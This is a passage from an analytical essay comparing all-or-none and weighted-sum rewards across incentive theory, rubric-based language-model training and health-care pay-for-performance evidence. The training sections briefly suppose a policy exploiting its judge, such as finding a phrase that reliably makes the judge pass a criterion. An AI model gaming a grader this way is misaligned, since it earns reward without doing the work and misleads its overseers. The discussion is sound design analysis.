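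Carroll (2015) states the general principle behind such contracts in *Robustness and Linear Contracts*. If an employer knows that the agent has only two possible actions, the cheapest way to get the agent to choose the harder one is to pay only for the outcome that best distinguishes it from the easier one. With two projects, joint success is four times as likely when the manager works on both as when the manager works on neither. Any other result is more likely when the manager does nothing, so the employer pays only for joint success.

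### How high to set a threshold

The same reasoning favours a demanding threshold when there is only one measure. In *Endogenous Criteria for Success*, Kirkegaard (2022) lets the employer choose both the bonus and the level of performance that earns it. Under the standard assumption that better performance is stronger evidence of effort, raising the threshold lowers the average pay needed to induce a given level of effort. The employer may have to raise the bonus, but the lower chance of paying it more than offsets the increase.

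Suppose average performance equals effort a, effort costs the agent a, and the chance of reaching a threshold t is e^(−t/a). The employer wants one unit of effort. At a threshold of 0.5, she must offer a bonus of 3.30, which the agent earns 61% of the time, so average pay is 2. At a threshold of 1, a bonus of 2.72 is enough, the agent earns it 37% of the time, and average pay falls to 1. Above 1, no bonus produces exactly one unit of effort, because the agent does nothing if the bonus is small and supplies more than one unit if it is large. Under certain regularity assumptions, Kirkegaard finds more generally that a harder criterion makes fewer levels of effort attainable but makes the remaining ones cheaper for the employer to induce.

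An employer who raises the threshold to save on pay can also distort the work. In Kirkegaard's example of a salesman, the threshold is the price, because the salesman succeeds only if he persuades the customer that the product is worth that much. The employer sets a higher price than would be best for the employer and the salesman together, given how hard the salesman works.

### The push to finish and the reason to give up

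For several criteria, a short derivation shows where an all-or-none reward is strong and where it is weak. If an agent meets each criterion i independently with probability pᵢ and the full reward is 1, the expected reward is p₁ × p₂ × … × pₖ. The gain from a small improvement in pᵢ is therefore

marginal incentive on criterion i = the product of all the other probabilities.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* derives the same expression for each of its groups of criteria, multiplied by the group's weight. With five criteria, the incentive on any one depends on the other four as follows.

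| Chance of meeting each of the other four | Incentive under all-or-none | Incentive under an equal weighted sum |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.2 |
| 0.67 | 0.20 | 0.2 |
| 0.30 | 0.008 | 0.2 |

With five criteria, an all-or-none reward gives an agent that is close to meeting them all about four times as much incentive to meet any one criterion as a weighted sum would. It gives an agent that is far from meeting them all about one twenty-fifth as much. The two rules give equal incentives when the agent has about a 67% chance of meeting each of the other criteria. With ten criteria, that chance rises to about 77%, so longer lists suit only stronger agents.

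The formula also implies that the weakest criterion has the largest incentive. If an agent meets each of four criteria 90% of the time and the fifth 30% of the time, improving the fifth raises the expected reward by 0.66 per unit, while improving any of the others raises it by 0.22. This is the main reason a designer who fears that easy criteria will crowd out a hard one might choose the all-or-none rule, but it works only while the product of the probabilities is not close to zero.

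The effect is stronger when the agent sees results along the way. Suppose the agent attempts five criteria once each, in turn. Each attempt subtracts 0.15 from its gain and succeeds 80% of the time, and meeting all five criteria adds 1. Working backwards from the last criterion gives the expected gain from continuing at each stage.

| Criteria met so far, with no failures | Expected gain from going on, all-or-none | Expected gain from the next attempt, weighted sum |
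|---|---|---|
| 4 | +0.65 | +0.01 |
| 3 | +0.37 | +0.01 |
| 2 | +0.15 | +0.01 |
| 1 | −0.03 | +0.01 |
| 0 | −0.15 | +0.01 |

Under the all-or-none reward, an agent who starts with two criteria already met will carry on, and one who starts with none will not try. With one criterion left, the agent would put effort worth up to 0.8 into the last attempt, compared with 0.16 under the weighted sum, and so may put more effort into finishing than that criterion deserves. The agent stops after a single failure because the reward is then out of reach. Under the weighted sum, the agent attempts all five criteria whatever happens.

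The same pattern appears when all the probabilities rise together. If the chance of meeting each of five criteria goes from 0.2 to 0.4, the chance of meeting all five rises by only 1 percentage point, while going from 0.6 to 0.8 raises it by 25 points. *The informativeness principle without the first-order approach* suggests that, over some range, moderate effort does little more than low effort to raise the chances of discovering a blockbuster drug or writing a best-selling book. An agent facing such odds compares high effort with very low effort, and small adjustments in between are seldom worthwhile.

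### Joint passes and judge errors

All-or-none scores fall quickly as criteria are added, even when performance on each criterion is good. An agent that meets each of seven criteria 90% of the time, independently, meets all seven only about 48% of the time (0.9⁷ ≈ 0.48). To meet all of ten criteria half the time, the agent must meet each one about 93% of the time.

The joint pass rate depends on whether failures on different criteria are independent. It stays at 0.9 if the same difficult cases fail all seven criteria, but drops to 0.3 if no case fails more than one. An agent can therefore have a low joint score without doing poorly on any one criterion, and two agents with the same pass rate on each criterion can have very different joint scores.

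Errors by the judge accumulate in the same way. If a judge wrongly fails 5% of the criteria that an answer meets, and its errors are independent, a perfect answer passes all ten criteria with probability 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60. Under an all-or-none rule, about 40% of perfect answers would therefore get no reward. With an equally weighted sum, a perfect answer would score 0.95 on average.

False passes do less harm. Suppose the judge also wrongly passes 5% of missed criteria. A perfect answer and one that misses one of ten criteria, each scored once, then compare as follows.

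| Rule | Perfect answer scores higher | Tie | Flawed answer scores higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| All-or-none | 58% | 41% | 1% |
| Equal weighted sum | 70% | 23% | 7% |

The all-or-none rule rarely scores the worse answer higher, but it often gives both answers the same score. That can be a good trade-off when rewarding bad work is harmful and the designer can collect many scores. The calculation assumes that the judge's errors are random. If an agent finds a phrase that reliably makes the judge pass a criterion, the false-pass rate on that criterion is close to 100%, and requiring all ten criteria doesn't protect against false passes on that one.

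Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating False Credit Propagation*, argue that hard gates on rubric criteria are brittle for similar reasons, and propose softening them. If a criterion depends on a prerequisite, they multiply its credit by q + (1 − q)λ, where q is the judge's probability that the answer meets the prerequisite and λ is the share of credit that survives if it doesn't. With q at 0.7 and λ at 0.2, the answer keeps 76% of the credit. A hard gate would give all of it or none, depending on whether the judge's score passed the cut-off. In their training runs, hard gating scored below a plain weighted sum, and the softened version scored above both.

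### Sparse rewards in training

GRPO gets no training signal from a group of answers that all fail, and an all-or-none reward can make such groups very common. The next table shows the chance that a group of eight answers contains both a pass and a fail, assuming the criteria are independent.

| Chance of meeting each criterion | Five criteria | Ten criteria |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2% | 0.005% |
| 0.5 | 22% | 0.8% |
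| 0.8 | 96% | 60% |
| 0.9 | 98% | 97% |

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* uses 64 prompts per training step, with eight answers to each. If an answer had a 50% chance of meeting each of ten criteria, an all-or-none reward would produce about one usable group every two steps. At 80%, it would produce about 38 per step. Training with this reward can therefore stall at the start but work well later, or with a policy that is already strong.

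This problem resembles giving up, but a larger reward does not fix it. In Laux's model, the employer offsets a low chance of success with a larger bonus, and the manager works for it because he knows it exists. But a policy learns only from rewards it has received in training. Under GRPO, a reward of 100 for a pass has the same effect as a reward of 1. A rare pass already produces a strong update, with an advantage of +2.65 for one pass among eight answers and −0.38 for each failure. The designer needs more frequent passes, which can come from easier prompts, more samples per prompt or fewer criteria that must all be met.

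Partial grouping is one way to tie fewer criteria together. Suppose ten criteria form five pairs, and an answer earns credit for a pair only by meeting both criteria. If the policy meets each criterion half the time, independently of the others, an answer completes any given pair one time in four. Most groups of eight answers will then contain different rewards. The drawback is that an answer can partly make up for failing one pair by completing another.

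### Fragile effort

*Multitask principal-agent problems* (Bond and Gomes, 2009) studies an agent who works on several tasks, such as a manager overseeing a set of projects. As Kirkegaard describes the model, each task succeeds or fails and pay depends on the number of successes. Bond and Gomes find that the best incentive schemes are generally fragile, so a small change in circumstances can make effort collapse, and this is their main objection to these schemes.

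A small example reproduces the effect. Suppose an agent chooses the probability p of meeting each of five criteria, at a cost of ½cp² per criterion, and earns 2.6 only if it meets all five. If c is 1, meeting all five with certainty costs 2.5, so the agent does so and gains 0.1. A 50% chance on each would lose money, because it costs 0.63 and earns only 0.08 on average. If c rises by 5%, certainty costs 2.63, more than the reward, and the agent stops working altogether. Under a weighted sum with the same maximum of 2.6, each criterion earns 0.52, and the same rise in c lowers the agent's choice of p only from 0.52 to about 0.50.

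Before the change, though, the all-or-none bonus produces perfect work, while the weighted sum produces work that meets all five criteria only 4% of the time. An employer could protect herself against the collapse by paying more than 2.6, but one who wants to minimise pay would cut the bonus towards 2.5, where the agent is indifferent between full effort and none.

Bond and Gomes also find that agents concentrate too much effort on a few tasks. In the example, a threshold just below all-or-none has this effect. If meeting four of the five criteria earns the whole reward, the agent saves 0.5 by ignoring one. Concentration also makes results more predictable than the employer may want. An agent who is certain to succeed on two tasks and ignores two others always has two successes, while an agent with a 50% chance on each of the four averages two but sometimes gets four.

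### The case for linear pay

Agents can also game thresholds by choosing when to work. Holmstrom and Milgrom address this problem in *Aggregation and Linearity in the Provision of Intertemporal Incentives* (1987), which underlies the linear contracts in their later multitask model. In slides for his Nobel lecture, Holmstrom (2018) contrasts their result with an example by the economist James Mirrlees, in which an employer gets close to the ideal outcome by punishing very rare failures very severely. Holmstrom notes that such a scheme invites gaming once the agent acts over time.

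Suppose a salesperson can land one contract in each of two months and learns the first result before the second month begins. If the bonus requires both contracts, a failure in the first month removes any reason to work in the second. If it requires only one, a success in the first month has the same effect. A fixed commission per contract gives the same incentive in the second month whatever happened in the first. A commission also removes the gain from moving results between periods. If a bonus requires ten sales in a month, someone who expects nine in each of two months can delay or advance one sale to get ten in one month and eight in the other, and so earn a bonus. Under a commission, 18 sales earn the same amount however they are split between the months.

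Holmstrom and Milgrom argue that linear pay is optimal in their model partly because the agent has a wide choice of strategies, which makes complicated pay rules easy to exploit. Carroll disagrees. He argues that linear pay is optimal because the agent's attitude to risk does not change with wealth and the conditions of work stay the same over time, so the best incentives from any moment on do not depend on what has happened so far.

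Carroll's own model offers a different defence. The employer knows some of the actions open to the agent but believes that there may be others, about which she knows nothing. She judges each contract by the worst result it could produce. Both sides are indifferent to risk, and pay cannot be negative. If the agent receives a share α of output, the employer receives (1 − α)/α times as much as the agent. An unknown action can tempt the agent only if it leaves the agent at least as well off as the known ones, so she can count on at least

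(1 − α)/α × the agent's best net payoff from the known actions.

Suppose one known action costs the agent 100 and produces output of 600 or 1,200 with equal probability, for an average of 900. With a one-third share of output, the agent nets 200 on average and the employer can count on an average of at least 400, the best guarantee available under Carroll's formula. Suppose the employer instead pays a bonus of 250 whenever output reaches 600. The known action then nets the agent 150 and gives the employer an average of 650, compared with 600 under the share. But the agent may also have a shortcut that costs nothing and produces 600 slightly more than 60% of the time and zero otherwise. Under the bonus, the agent would prefer the shortcut, and the employer's average return would fall to about 210. Under the share, the shortcut would earn the agent only about 120, so the agent would choose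 the known action.

| Contract | Employer's return if the agent takes the known action | Guaranteed return |
|---|---|---|
| One-third share | 600 | 400 |
| Bonus of 250 for reaching 600 | 650 | 210 |

The comparison depends on the employer not knowing all the agent's options. Palomino and Prat (2002), in *Risk Taking and Optimal Contracts for Money Managers*, find that under general conditions a fixed bonus for returns above a threshold is optimal even when the manager controls how risky the portfolio is. In their model, the employer knows what choices the manager has and can set the threshold accordingly. Carroll cautions economists against citing his result to justify linear pay in models where the employer knows all the agent's options. He also excludes cases in which the agent could gain a great deal from harmful actions, such as stealing the output.

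*Randomization and the Robustness of Linear Contracts* (Kambhampati, Peng and colleagues, 2025) shows that an employer can improve on Carroll's guarantee by drawing the agent's share at random before offering it. Every contract she might draw can still be linear. But the paper also cites related models in which the best contract for the worst case is not linear.

### When each set of assumptions holds

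The dispute is partly about what "linear" means. In Carroll's model, the employer pays a share of the output she values, which need not be a weighted sum of criteria. If a product is worth 100 when every part works and nothing otherwise, a one-third share pays 33 or zero, so this all-or-none reward is linear in value. A weighted sum of criteria is linear in value only if each criterion is worth something by itself, as when a patient benefits from one recommended treatment even if the clinic forgets another. MacDonald and Marx's model is closer to the all-or-none case, since success on one activity is worth more to the employer when the others succeed too.

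Even when only complete success has value, the bonus has to suit the person who might earn it. The employer in Laux's model knows the chances of success and the cost of effort, and can set the bonus accordingly. A health-care payer or a school system usually offers one rule to many people of different ability, so some are close to meeting it and others are too far away to try. Timing matters much more for a salesperson who watches a quarterly total build up than for a candidate who sits one examination and learns the result afterwards.

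When a developer trains a language model, rewards cost nothing, so Laux's saving on bonuses is irrelevant. The argument about complements still applies because it concerns which behaviour the reward favours. A policy that receives its score only after finishing an answer cannot coast or give up in response to a running total, although sparse rewards can stop it from learning. Carroll's unknown actions closely resemble the unforeseen ways a policy finds to satisfy a judge. But his guarantee holds only if the measured output is what the employer values. A rubric score is a proxy for the quality of an answer, so a reward that is linear in the score guarantees nothing about the quality itself.

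## Evidence from health-care payment

Since the 1990s, insurers and public health services have paid doctors and hospitals extra for meeting quality targets, which is known as pay for performance. Most schemes reward several targets at once, so their designers must choose among weighted sums, thresholds and all-or-none rules. Van Herck, De Smedt and colleagues (2010), in *Systematic review*, collected 128 evaluations and found that quality typically improved by about 5%, with wide variation between schemes and between measures. Only nine of the evaluations were randomised. Fixed thresholds and sliding scales each worked in some schemes and had no clear effect in others, so the review does not settle which rule is better. Studies that score the same patients in two ways, or follow one scheme through a change of rules, are more informative.

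### Counting only complete care

Nolan and Berwick made the best-known case for all-or-none measurement in *All-or-None Measurement Raises the Bar on Performance* (2006). In their diabetes example, between 37.4% and 92.4% of patients met each measure, but only 7.6% met all seven. They argued that patients want complete care, and that a clinic can provide it reliably only by organising its work as a system. Shwartz and colleagues quote their view that health care "should not be satisfied with partial credit or incomplete execution".

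Nolan and Berwick also valued the all-or-none measure because it is sensitive to improvement when performance is already good. Suppose a clinic delivers each of seven items to 95% of patients, independently of the other items, and then raises every rate to 99%. The average score rises by only 4 points, while the share of patients who receive all seven items rises from 70% to 93%.

Hospitals apply the same idea in care bundles, short sets of treatments that every patient with a given condition should receive every time. *Combining QOF data with the care bundle approach* (de Wet, McKay and Bowie, 2012) describes bundles built from records that nine general practices in the west of Scotland already kept for a national payment scheme. The table compares the paper's results with the share of patients who would have passed every indicator if failures were independent, calculated by multiplying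 each indicator's pass rate.

| Condition | Indicators | Range of single rates | All met, if failures were independent | All met, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronic lung disease | 3 | 87.7–95.0% | 79% | 82.0% |
| Chronic kidney disease | 3 | 76.9–98.8% | 68% | 69.0% |
| Stroke | 4 | 86.7–96.6% | 72% | 74.1% |
| Coronary heart disease | 6 | 82.6–99.0% | 60% | 64.0% |
| Diabetes | 8 | 82.9–98.5% | 49% | 58.4% |

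For most conditions, the actual figure is only slightly higher than the figure expected if each item were met independently. The gaps in care were therefore spread across many patients, most of whom missed one or two items. The diabetes score is low largely because its list is long, so comparing it with the score for a three-item bundle would be unfair.

The true shares were probably somewhat lower, because de Wet and colleagues counted patients whom a practice had excluded from an indicator as having received the care. The practices had also volunteered, and their doctors included senior medical educators.

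Shubrook and colleagues (2010), in *'All-or-None' (Bundled) Process and Outcome Indicators of Diabetes Care*, found more clustering of missed care among 7,333 patients at 95 American training programmes for doctors. The programmes delivered 77.3% of the recommended tests and treatments, and 33.5% of patients received all eight. If failures had been independent, no more than about 13% would have received all eight. Some patients must therefore have missed several items, which can be seen only by comparing the two scores.

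One practice's score in the Scottish study depended heavily on the scoring rule. The practice had recorded a lung-function test for only 52.1% of its patients with chronic lung disease, but met the other two indicators for about 95%. Its bundle score was 47.9%, whereas under the national scheme's points system it would have earned roughly 81% of the points available for the three indicators.

Shubrook and colleagues object that all-or-none scoring treats every component as equally important and holds doctors responsible for results that depend partly on their patients, such as blood pressure. It may therefore penalise those who work in poor areas or encourage doctors to avoid difficult patients. They suggest that payers use the item-by-item score to set a minimum standard, with penalties for falling short, and reserve the all-or-none score for bonuses. De Wet and colleagues add that hospitals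 have found high bundle scores hard to sustain, with rates often below 50%, and that the effect of bundles on patients' health in general practice was unknown.

### Points between two thresholds

The records in the Scottish study came from the Quality and Outcomes Framework, which the UK introduced in 2004 to pay general practices for quality. It is one of the largest schemes of its kind. In its first year it provided about a quarter of a typical senior general practitioner's pay, according to *"Mind the gap!" Evaluation of the performance gap attributable to exception reporting* (Fleetcroft, Steel and colleagues, 2008). Practices could earn up to 1,050 points, 550 of them for clinical care.

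The total is a weighted sum, but each indicator has its own lower and upper threshold. A practice earns nothing on an indicator until it reaches the lower threshold, then earns points in proportion to its progress, up to the maximum at the upper threshold. The upper threshold limits compensation between indicators, because a practice with poor blood-pressure control can't make up the lost points by exceeding the upper threshold for another condition.

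Fleetcroft and colleagues give the example of an indicator that measures the share of patients with heart disease and a weakened left ventricle who take an ACE inhibitor, a drug that eases the strain on the heart. In 2005–06 the thresholds were 25% and 70%, the maximum was 10 points, and a point was worth £124.60 to a typical practice. If 100 patients qualified, each additional patient treated between the thresholds earned the practice about £28.

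| Patients treated | Patients excluded | Reported rate | Points | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0 | 25% | 0 | £0 |
| 63 | 0 | 63% | 8.4 | £1,052 |
| 70 | 0 | 70% | 10 | £1,246 |
| 90 | 0 | 90% | 10 | £1,246 |
| 63 | 10 | 70% | 10 | £1,246 |

The last row depends on exception reporting, a rule that lets practices exclude a patient from the count for approved reasons such as terminal illness, a reaction to the drug, or failure to attend after three invitations. In the example, excluding ten untreated patients earns as much as treating seven more.

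Practices in England earned an average of 96% of the available points, more than the health service's negotiators had expected. Fleetcroft and colleagues compared the share of the maximum payment that practices received with the share of eligible patients who received the care. Across 65 indicators in 8,407 English practices, the average gap was 13.3 percentage points. Upper thresholds below 100% accounted for 52% of this gap and exclusions for the rest. The largest gap, 48 percentage points, was for beta blockers, which are drugs for heart disease.

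### What happened above the upper threshold

Many practices went on treating patients after reaching the upper threshold, above which they earned no further reward. Doran, Kontopantelis and colleagues (2014), in *Setting performance targets in pay for performance programmes*, report that average achievement exceeded this threshold on 66 of 71 clinical indicators, which suggests that professional standards mattered as well as money. However, improvement stalled after the first three years, and Doran and colleagues think the lack of further reward may be one reason. It may also help explain why the practices with the lowest initial scores improved fastest, although schemes with other designs have shown the same pattern.

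Most of the framework's threshold increases left the threshold below what practices were already achieving, so there was little chance to test the effect of a higher one. The most informative increase came in 2006–07, when the upper threshold for beta blockers rose from 50% to 60%. It affected 1,748 practices whose reported rates had been between those two figures. Their average reported rate had risen by 0.3 percentage points the year before, and it rose by 11.1 points after the change, from 55.7% to 66.8%.

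Actual prescribing rose by only 1.9 points. Most of the apparent improvement came from exclusions, which rose from 15.8% to 25.8% of patients. Some of the added exclusions may have been legitimate ones that practices hadn't bothered to record while they were already earning the maximum.

A smaller change in the same year had a better comparison group. The upper threshold for flu vaccination rose from 85% to 90% for patients with coronary heart disease but stayed the same for three other conditions. Vaccination rose by 0.41 percentage points more for patients with heart disease than for those with the other conditions, and exclusions rose by 0.26 percentage points more. Practices with lower initial rates increased vaccination more.

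Fleetcroft and colleagues proposed raising every upper threshold to 100%. They argued that exception reporting already protects patients for whom a treatment would be wrong, so there is no reason to pay practices the maximum for incomplete coverage. The beta-blocker episode suggests that practices might respond partly by excluding more patients. Researchers who advised on the scheme proposed a cap of 95%, partly because they feared that a higher target would lead to overtreatment and cause small practices to lose money over one or two patients.

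The incentive also depends on how steeply pay rises between the thresholds. In 2012 the government decided to set each upper threshold at the level the best quarter of practices had reached, and each lower threshold 40 percentage points below it. For cholesterol control in diabetes, this put the thresholds at about 85% and 45%. The median practice, at 81%, would have earned about 90% of the maximum without any improvement. Raising the lower threshold would have increased the pay for each additional patient, but small clinical differences would then have produced large differences in pay.

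### How often practices misused exclusions

Direct evidence of misuse is scarce. Van Herck and colleagues found only three studies that measured gaming, and cited an estimate that practices had wrongly excluded 0.87% of patients. Fleetcroft and colleagues reported that the overall exclusion rate in England in 2005–06 was 5.55%, and that 5.4% of practices excluded more than 10% of their patients on average. A high rate does not prove gaming, because practices differ in how many frail or unwilling patients they have.

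In *The impact of primary care funding on health inequalities*, Holdroyd, McCann and colleagues (2025) combined 14 earlier reviews, 12 of which covered pay for performance. They conclude that doctors can game exception reporting, which lets them exclude patients from the reported score. Older patients, poorer patients and those with several illnesses were slightly more likely to be excluded, and excluded patients were more likely to die in the following year. Some of the higher death rate would be expected without gaming, since terminal illness and extreme frailty are valid grounds for exclusion. The exclusions also mean that the score omits some of the patients at greatest risk.

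The low estimate of wrongful exclusions is compatible with the jump after the beta-blocker change. The estimate is an average over the patients in one study, while the jump occurred in a group of practices that could suddenly earn money by excluding patients.

The multitask model in the section on weighted sums predicts that the framework would draw effort away from care that earned no points, but there is little evidence on whether it did. Van Herck and colleagues cite one study in which improvement on unrewarded measures for asthma and heart disease slowed after performance reached a plateau. In another, patients with conditions outside the framework benefited when doctors gave them the same kinds of care that the framework rewarded.

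### Hospital composites

The best-known American scheme to pay hospitals on composite scores was the Premier demonstration, run by Medicare, the public insurer for older people. Researchers compared the participating hospitals with others that published the same quality data but could not earn the bonus. *The Effects of Pay for Performance in Hospitals* (2014) reports that over two years the participating hospitals improved more on measures of care, such as the share of heart-attack patients who received aspirin. Later studies also found short-term gains on such measures, but improvements in patients' health were harder to achieve. Van Herck and colleagues cite a report that the penalties on weak hospitals did not raise enough money to pay the bonuses.

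The comparison isolates the effect of payment better than a before-and-after study would, because both groups published their results. It cannot show whether a composite was the right rule, because no group received the same money only for complete care.

Composite scores can create odd incentives even without gaming. Shwartz and colleagues show this with the hospital from the earlier equal-weights example, which records three kinds of adverse event. Suppose each kind is weighted by its share of the hospital's events. If the hospital prevents ten events of the first kind, its composite adverse-event rate worsens from 0.508 to 0.538, because some of the weight shifts from the first kind to the second, which has the highest rate. Weighting by the number of patients at risk avoids this, because preventing any ten events then lowers the score from 0.400 to 0.350. The designer can also calculate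 the weights from all hospitals together, so that no single hospital can change its own weights much.

Some organisations, such as the Society of Thoracic Surgeons, combine the two approaches. The Society scores heart-bypass operations in several areas and adds up the scores. In one area, a patient counts as a success only after receiving all four recommended elements of care around the operation, and in another, only if none of five major complications occurs. This is an example of the grouped rule described in the first section.

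### Paying only for the whole bundle

In April 2010, under its best practice tariff, England began paying hospitals a supplement for each hip-fracture patient whose care met every one of a set of conditions. *A comparison of methods for health policy evaluation with controlled pre‐post designs* gives the supplement as £445 per admission in 2010–11. The following year, the tariff payments made up 14% of what hospitals received for hip-fracture care, a large share for a quality bonus.

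One condition is that surgery takes place within 36 hours. *Achieving hip fracture surgery within 36 hours* reports that hospitals met it for only 71.4% of patients and lost £15.9 million in payments as a result. Hospitals could not have earned the supplement for a larger share of patients than this, however well they did on the other conditions. This gives a hospital a strong reason to fix whatever delays its operations.

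The tariff applies the all-or-none rule to each patient separately. A hospital that fails with one patient can still earn the full supplement for the next, so a bad month does not remove the incentive for the rest of the year. But the incentive can disappear for an individual patient. Once someone has waited 37 hours, the hospital earns no more for operating at 38 hours than at 60, and nothing extra for meeting the remaining conditions. Doctors still have strong clinical reasons to operate soon and meet those conditions.

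A national tariff is difficult to evaluate because researchers need to know what would have happened without it. *Incentivizing Hospital Quality Through Care Bundling*, published in 2025, compares England with Wales, where hospitals follow the same clinical guidelines for hip fractures and have similar pay structures for staff. The two health services have become less alike since 1999, so the comparison depends on there being no other relevant policy differences between them. *A comparison of methods*, which re-analyses the tariff with several statistical techniques, notes that several earlier studies found that hospital schemes did not have the desired effect. It also notes criticism that research on such schemes has not produced reliable estimates of their effects.

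The Geisinger health system in Pennsylvania tried a diabetes bundle that combined tests, vaccinations and results such as blood pressure. Shubrook and colleagues summarise the evaluation by Weber and colleagues, which found that within a year significantly more patients had reached their targets for blood sugar and blood pressure and received a pneumonia vaccine. Geisinger used its electronic records to support the bundle, so the improvement can't be credited to the all-or-none rule alone. Reminders on a doctor's screen could have raised the same rates under a weighted sum.

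Minnesota also uses all-or-none measures in public reports and payment programmes. According to Shwartz and colleagues, its measures have five components for diabetes, four for vascular disease and three for asthma. These lists are short enough that most clinics can achieve complete care.

### Whether poor performers give up

In theory, an agent far below a threshold may stop trying. Dowd, Feldman and Nersesian (2013), in *Setting Pay for Performance Targets*, looked for this among American medical practices that could earn a reward for prescribing generic drugs. A practice received its whole reward if its generic prescribing rate reached a target for its specialty, and nothing otherwise. The targets rose each year.

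Dowd and colleagues estimate that without any reward the average generic rate would have settled at 58.3%. In their model, a target of 77% raises the average the most, to 65.8%. With a target above 80%, practices that would naturally settle below 58.3% do no better than they would without the scheme. The best target is therefore only about three points below the level at which the weaker practices stop responding, so a designer who overshoots slightly could get no improvement from the practices with the most room for it.

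These figures come from a model fitted to one network's data, and the reward depended on a single measure. Two other studies found no such discouragement. Feng and colleagues used Scottish data to examine the 2006 rise in thresholds under the UK framework. According to Healthcare Economist's *P4P in the UK* (2014), they found that practices with very low scores were not discouraged, and the weakest group improved the most. The blog notes that the improvement could be regression to the mean, since practices with an unusually bad year tend to recover anyway. *In-kind incentives and health worker performance*, which reports an experiment in El Salvador, found that a non-linear scheme improved performance among providers both well below and well above the threshold.

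Part of the explanation may be that the UK framework pays on a sliding scale. A practice at 45% on an indicator with thresholds of 40% and 90% earns something for every additional patient, even if it cannot reach 90%. In Dowd and colleagues' scheme, it would earn nothing until it reached the target. *Does payment for performance increase performance inequalities across health providers?*, on a scheme in Tanzania, similarly distinguishes a single threshold, which favours providers just below it, from several thresholds, which can give weaker providers a nearer target.

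### Higher thresholds or larger bonuses

Hawaii's largest health insurer set several thresholds for each quality measure. Doctors earned more of the bonus as they passed the 10th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 90th national percentiles, and received an additional payment for improving on the previous year. The payments were large for such schemes, averaging about $30,000 to $42,000 per doctor per year from 2012. *Physician responses to nonlinear contracts* (Bond, 2019) used data on 514 doctors to separate the effect of the thresholds from that of the bonus.

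In 2015 the thresholds for breast cancer screening rose by about six percentage points, while those for other measures moved by less than one. The increase occurred because the national measure had switched to an older group of women, which raised the percentiles, and not because of anything the Hawaiian doctors did. In the next quarter, the share of patients screened rose by 1.3 to 2.0 points relative to matched measures with stable thresholds. The effect lasted one quarter, as Bond expected, because the bonus depended on screening over a longer period and one quarter of extra screening was enough to raise the running total.

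Bond tested the effect of bonus size using a change in 2014, when the insurer stopped giving extra weight to a kidney check for diabetic patients. The bonus for the check fell by about 40% relative to other measures, and she detected no change in how often doctors performed it. Her estimate was imprecise, so she could not rule out a clinically meaningful response.

Across all the measures she studied, Bond estimates that raising a threshold by one point increased performance in the next quarter by 0.3 to 0.5 points. She found no average response to the size of the bonus. Doctors with low scores responded more to thresholds, and those with high scores responded weakly to money. Because there were five thresholds, even the lowest-scoring doctors always had another one within reach, which may be why they did not give up.

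Bond concludes that small increases in thresholds are a cheap way to improve care. She studied small changes to a scheme that doctors already knew, so her findings provide little evidence about the effects of a single high threshold. In the UK, an increase in the beta-blocker threshold mostly led to exclusions, so a payer who copies the Hawaiian approach would need to check that the additional successes are real.

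In the Hawaiian data, Bond (2018), in *Nonlinear Physician Performance Contracts*, found no sign that screening rose near the end of each bonus period, as it should have if people work hardest just before a deadline. In other settings, behaviour does follow the payment rule closely. *Examining organisational responses to performance-based financial incentive systems* studied flu vaccination among English health-service staff from 2012–13 to 2019–20 and found a threshold effect that moved when the payment threshold moved. It also cites a study of emergency departments in England, where recorded waits bunched just before the four-hour target.

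### The number of indicators

Direct evidence on dilution is very limited. None of the studies described here varied the number of indicators while holding total payment constant and then measured performance on each indicator.

In 2013 the Hawaii insurer added many new measures but increased the total bonus only slightly, so the maximum bonus on each existing measure fell. Bond could not estimate the effect of this dilution because the change reached all the measures at once and left no control group. Her other results suggest that the effect could be small or large. If doctors barely respond to the size of a bonus, cutting it by a third to pay for new measures should do little harm. But she also found signs that doctors have limited effort to divide among measures, so a new measure could draw effort away from the old ones even if their bonuses stayed the same.

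The UK framework paid for dozens of indicators, many worth less than 1% of the total. In de Wet and colleagues' nine practices, flu vaccination after a stroke was worth 2 points and reached 93.7%, while blood-pressure control in diabetes was worth 18 points and reached 85.9%. Practices did not ignore the small payments. But the comparison can't measure dilution, because controlling blood pressure is much harder than giving an injection.

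Reviews have not filled the gap. Van Herck and colleagues found no clear relationship between the size of an incentive and its effect. They use "dilution" to mean that an American doctor deals with several insurers, each covering only some patients and running its own scheme, so each incentive is small. That problem can arise even if every insurer uses a single indicator. *How are pay-for-performance schemes in healthcare designed in low- and middle-income countries?* (Kovacs, Powell-Jackson and colleagues, 2020) examined 41 schemes in 29 countries. Information on the average size of payments was missing for 73% of the schemes, and on how payments were calculated for 22%. Without those details, nobody can work out what each indicator was worth.

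### How the rule changes who wins

The choice between a composite and an all-or-none score sometimes barely affects how hospitals rank. Shwartz and colleagues describe a study by Eapen and colleagues, who scored 334 hospitals both ways on six measures of heart-attack care, using data on more than 194,000 patients. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.93. But the all-or-none scores were about twice as spread out, so a payment proportional to the score would have varied more between hospitals.

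The rule for combining measures matters more when the measures are many and varied. Reeves and colleagues scored 16 British practices on 200 measures covering 23 conditions. Switching between averaging over measures and averaging over patients moved 56% of the practices by more than a quarter of the ranking. In a second analysis, with 60 practices and three conditions, most methods agreed closely, but the all-or-none ranking correlated at only about 0.80 with the others.

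*How are medical groups identified as high-performing?* (Ahluwalia, Damberg and colleagues, 2019) examined what happens when a provider must do well in every area, using public data on quality, cost, access and patient experience for 58 medical groups in Minnesota. A group counted as a high performer in an area only if it did well on every measure in that area.

| Standard in all four areas | Groups that met it |
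|---|---|
| Top 25% | 0 |
| Top 35% | 0 |
| Top 40% | 1 |
| Top 50% | 2 |

Chance would produce much the same result as the one observed, in which no group ranked in the top quarter in every area. If each of the 58 groups had an independent one-in-four chance in each of the four areas, the expected number of winners would be 58 ÷ 256, or about 0.2. Requiring success on several measures within an area lowers the odds further. The result is therefore weak evidence that the state's doctors perform poorly. It mainly shows that doing well in one area does little to predict doing well in the others, and that the number of groups meeting a joint standard falls quickly as areas are added.

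Fixed standards were just as sensitive. No group scored at least 70% on every measure, three scored at least 60% and 16 scored at least 50%. The 50% standard in effect ranked groups on diabetes care alone, because nearly every group passed the other measures. Diabetes care was the hardest measure partly because Minnesota scores that measure itself all-or-none.

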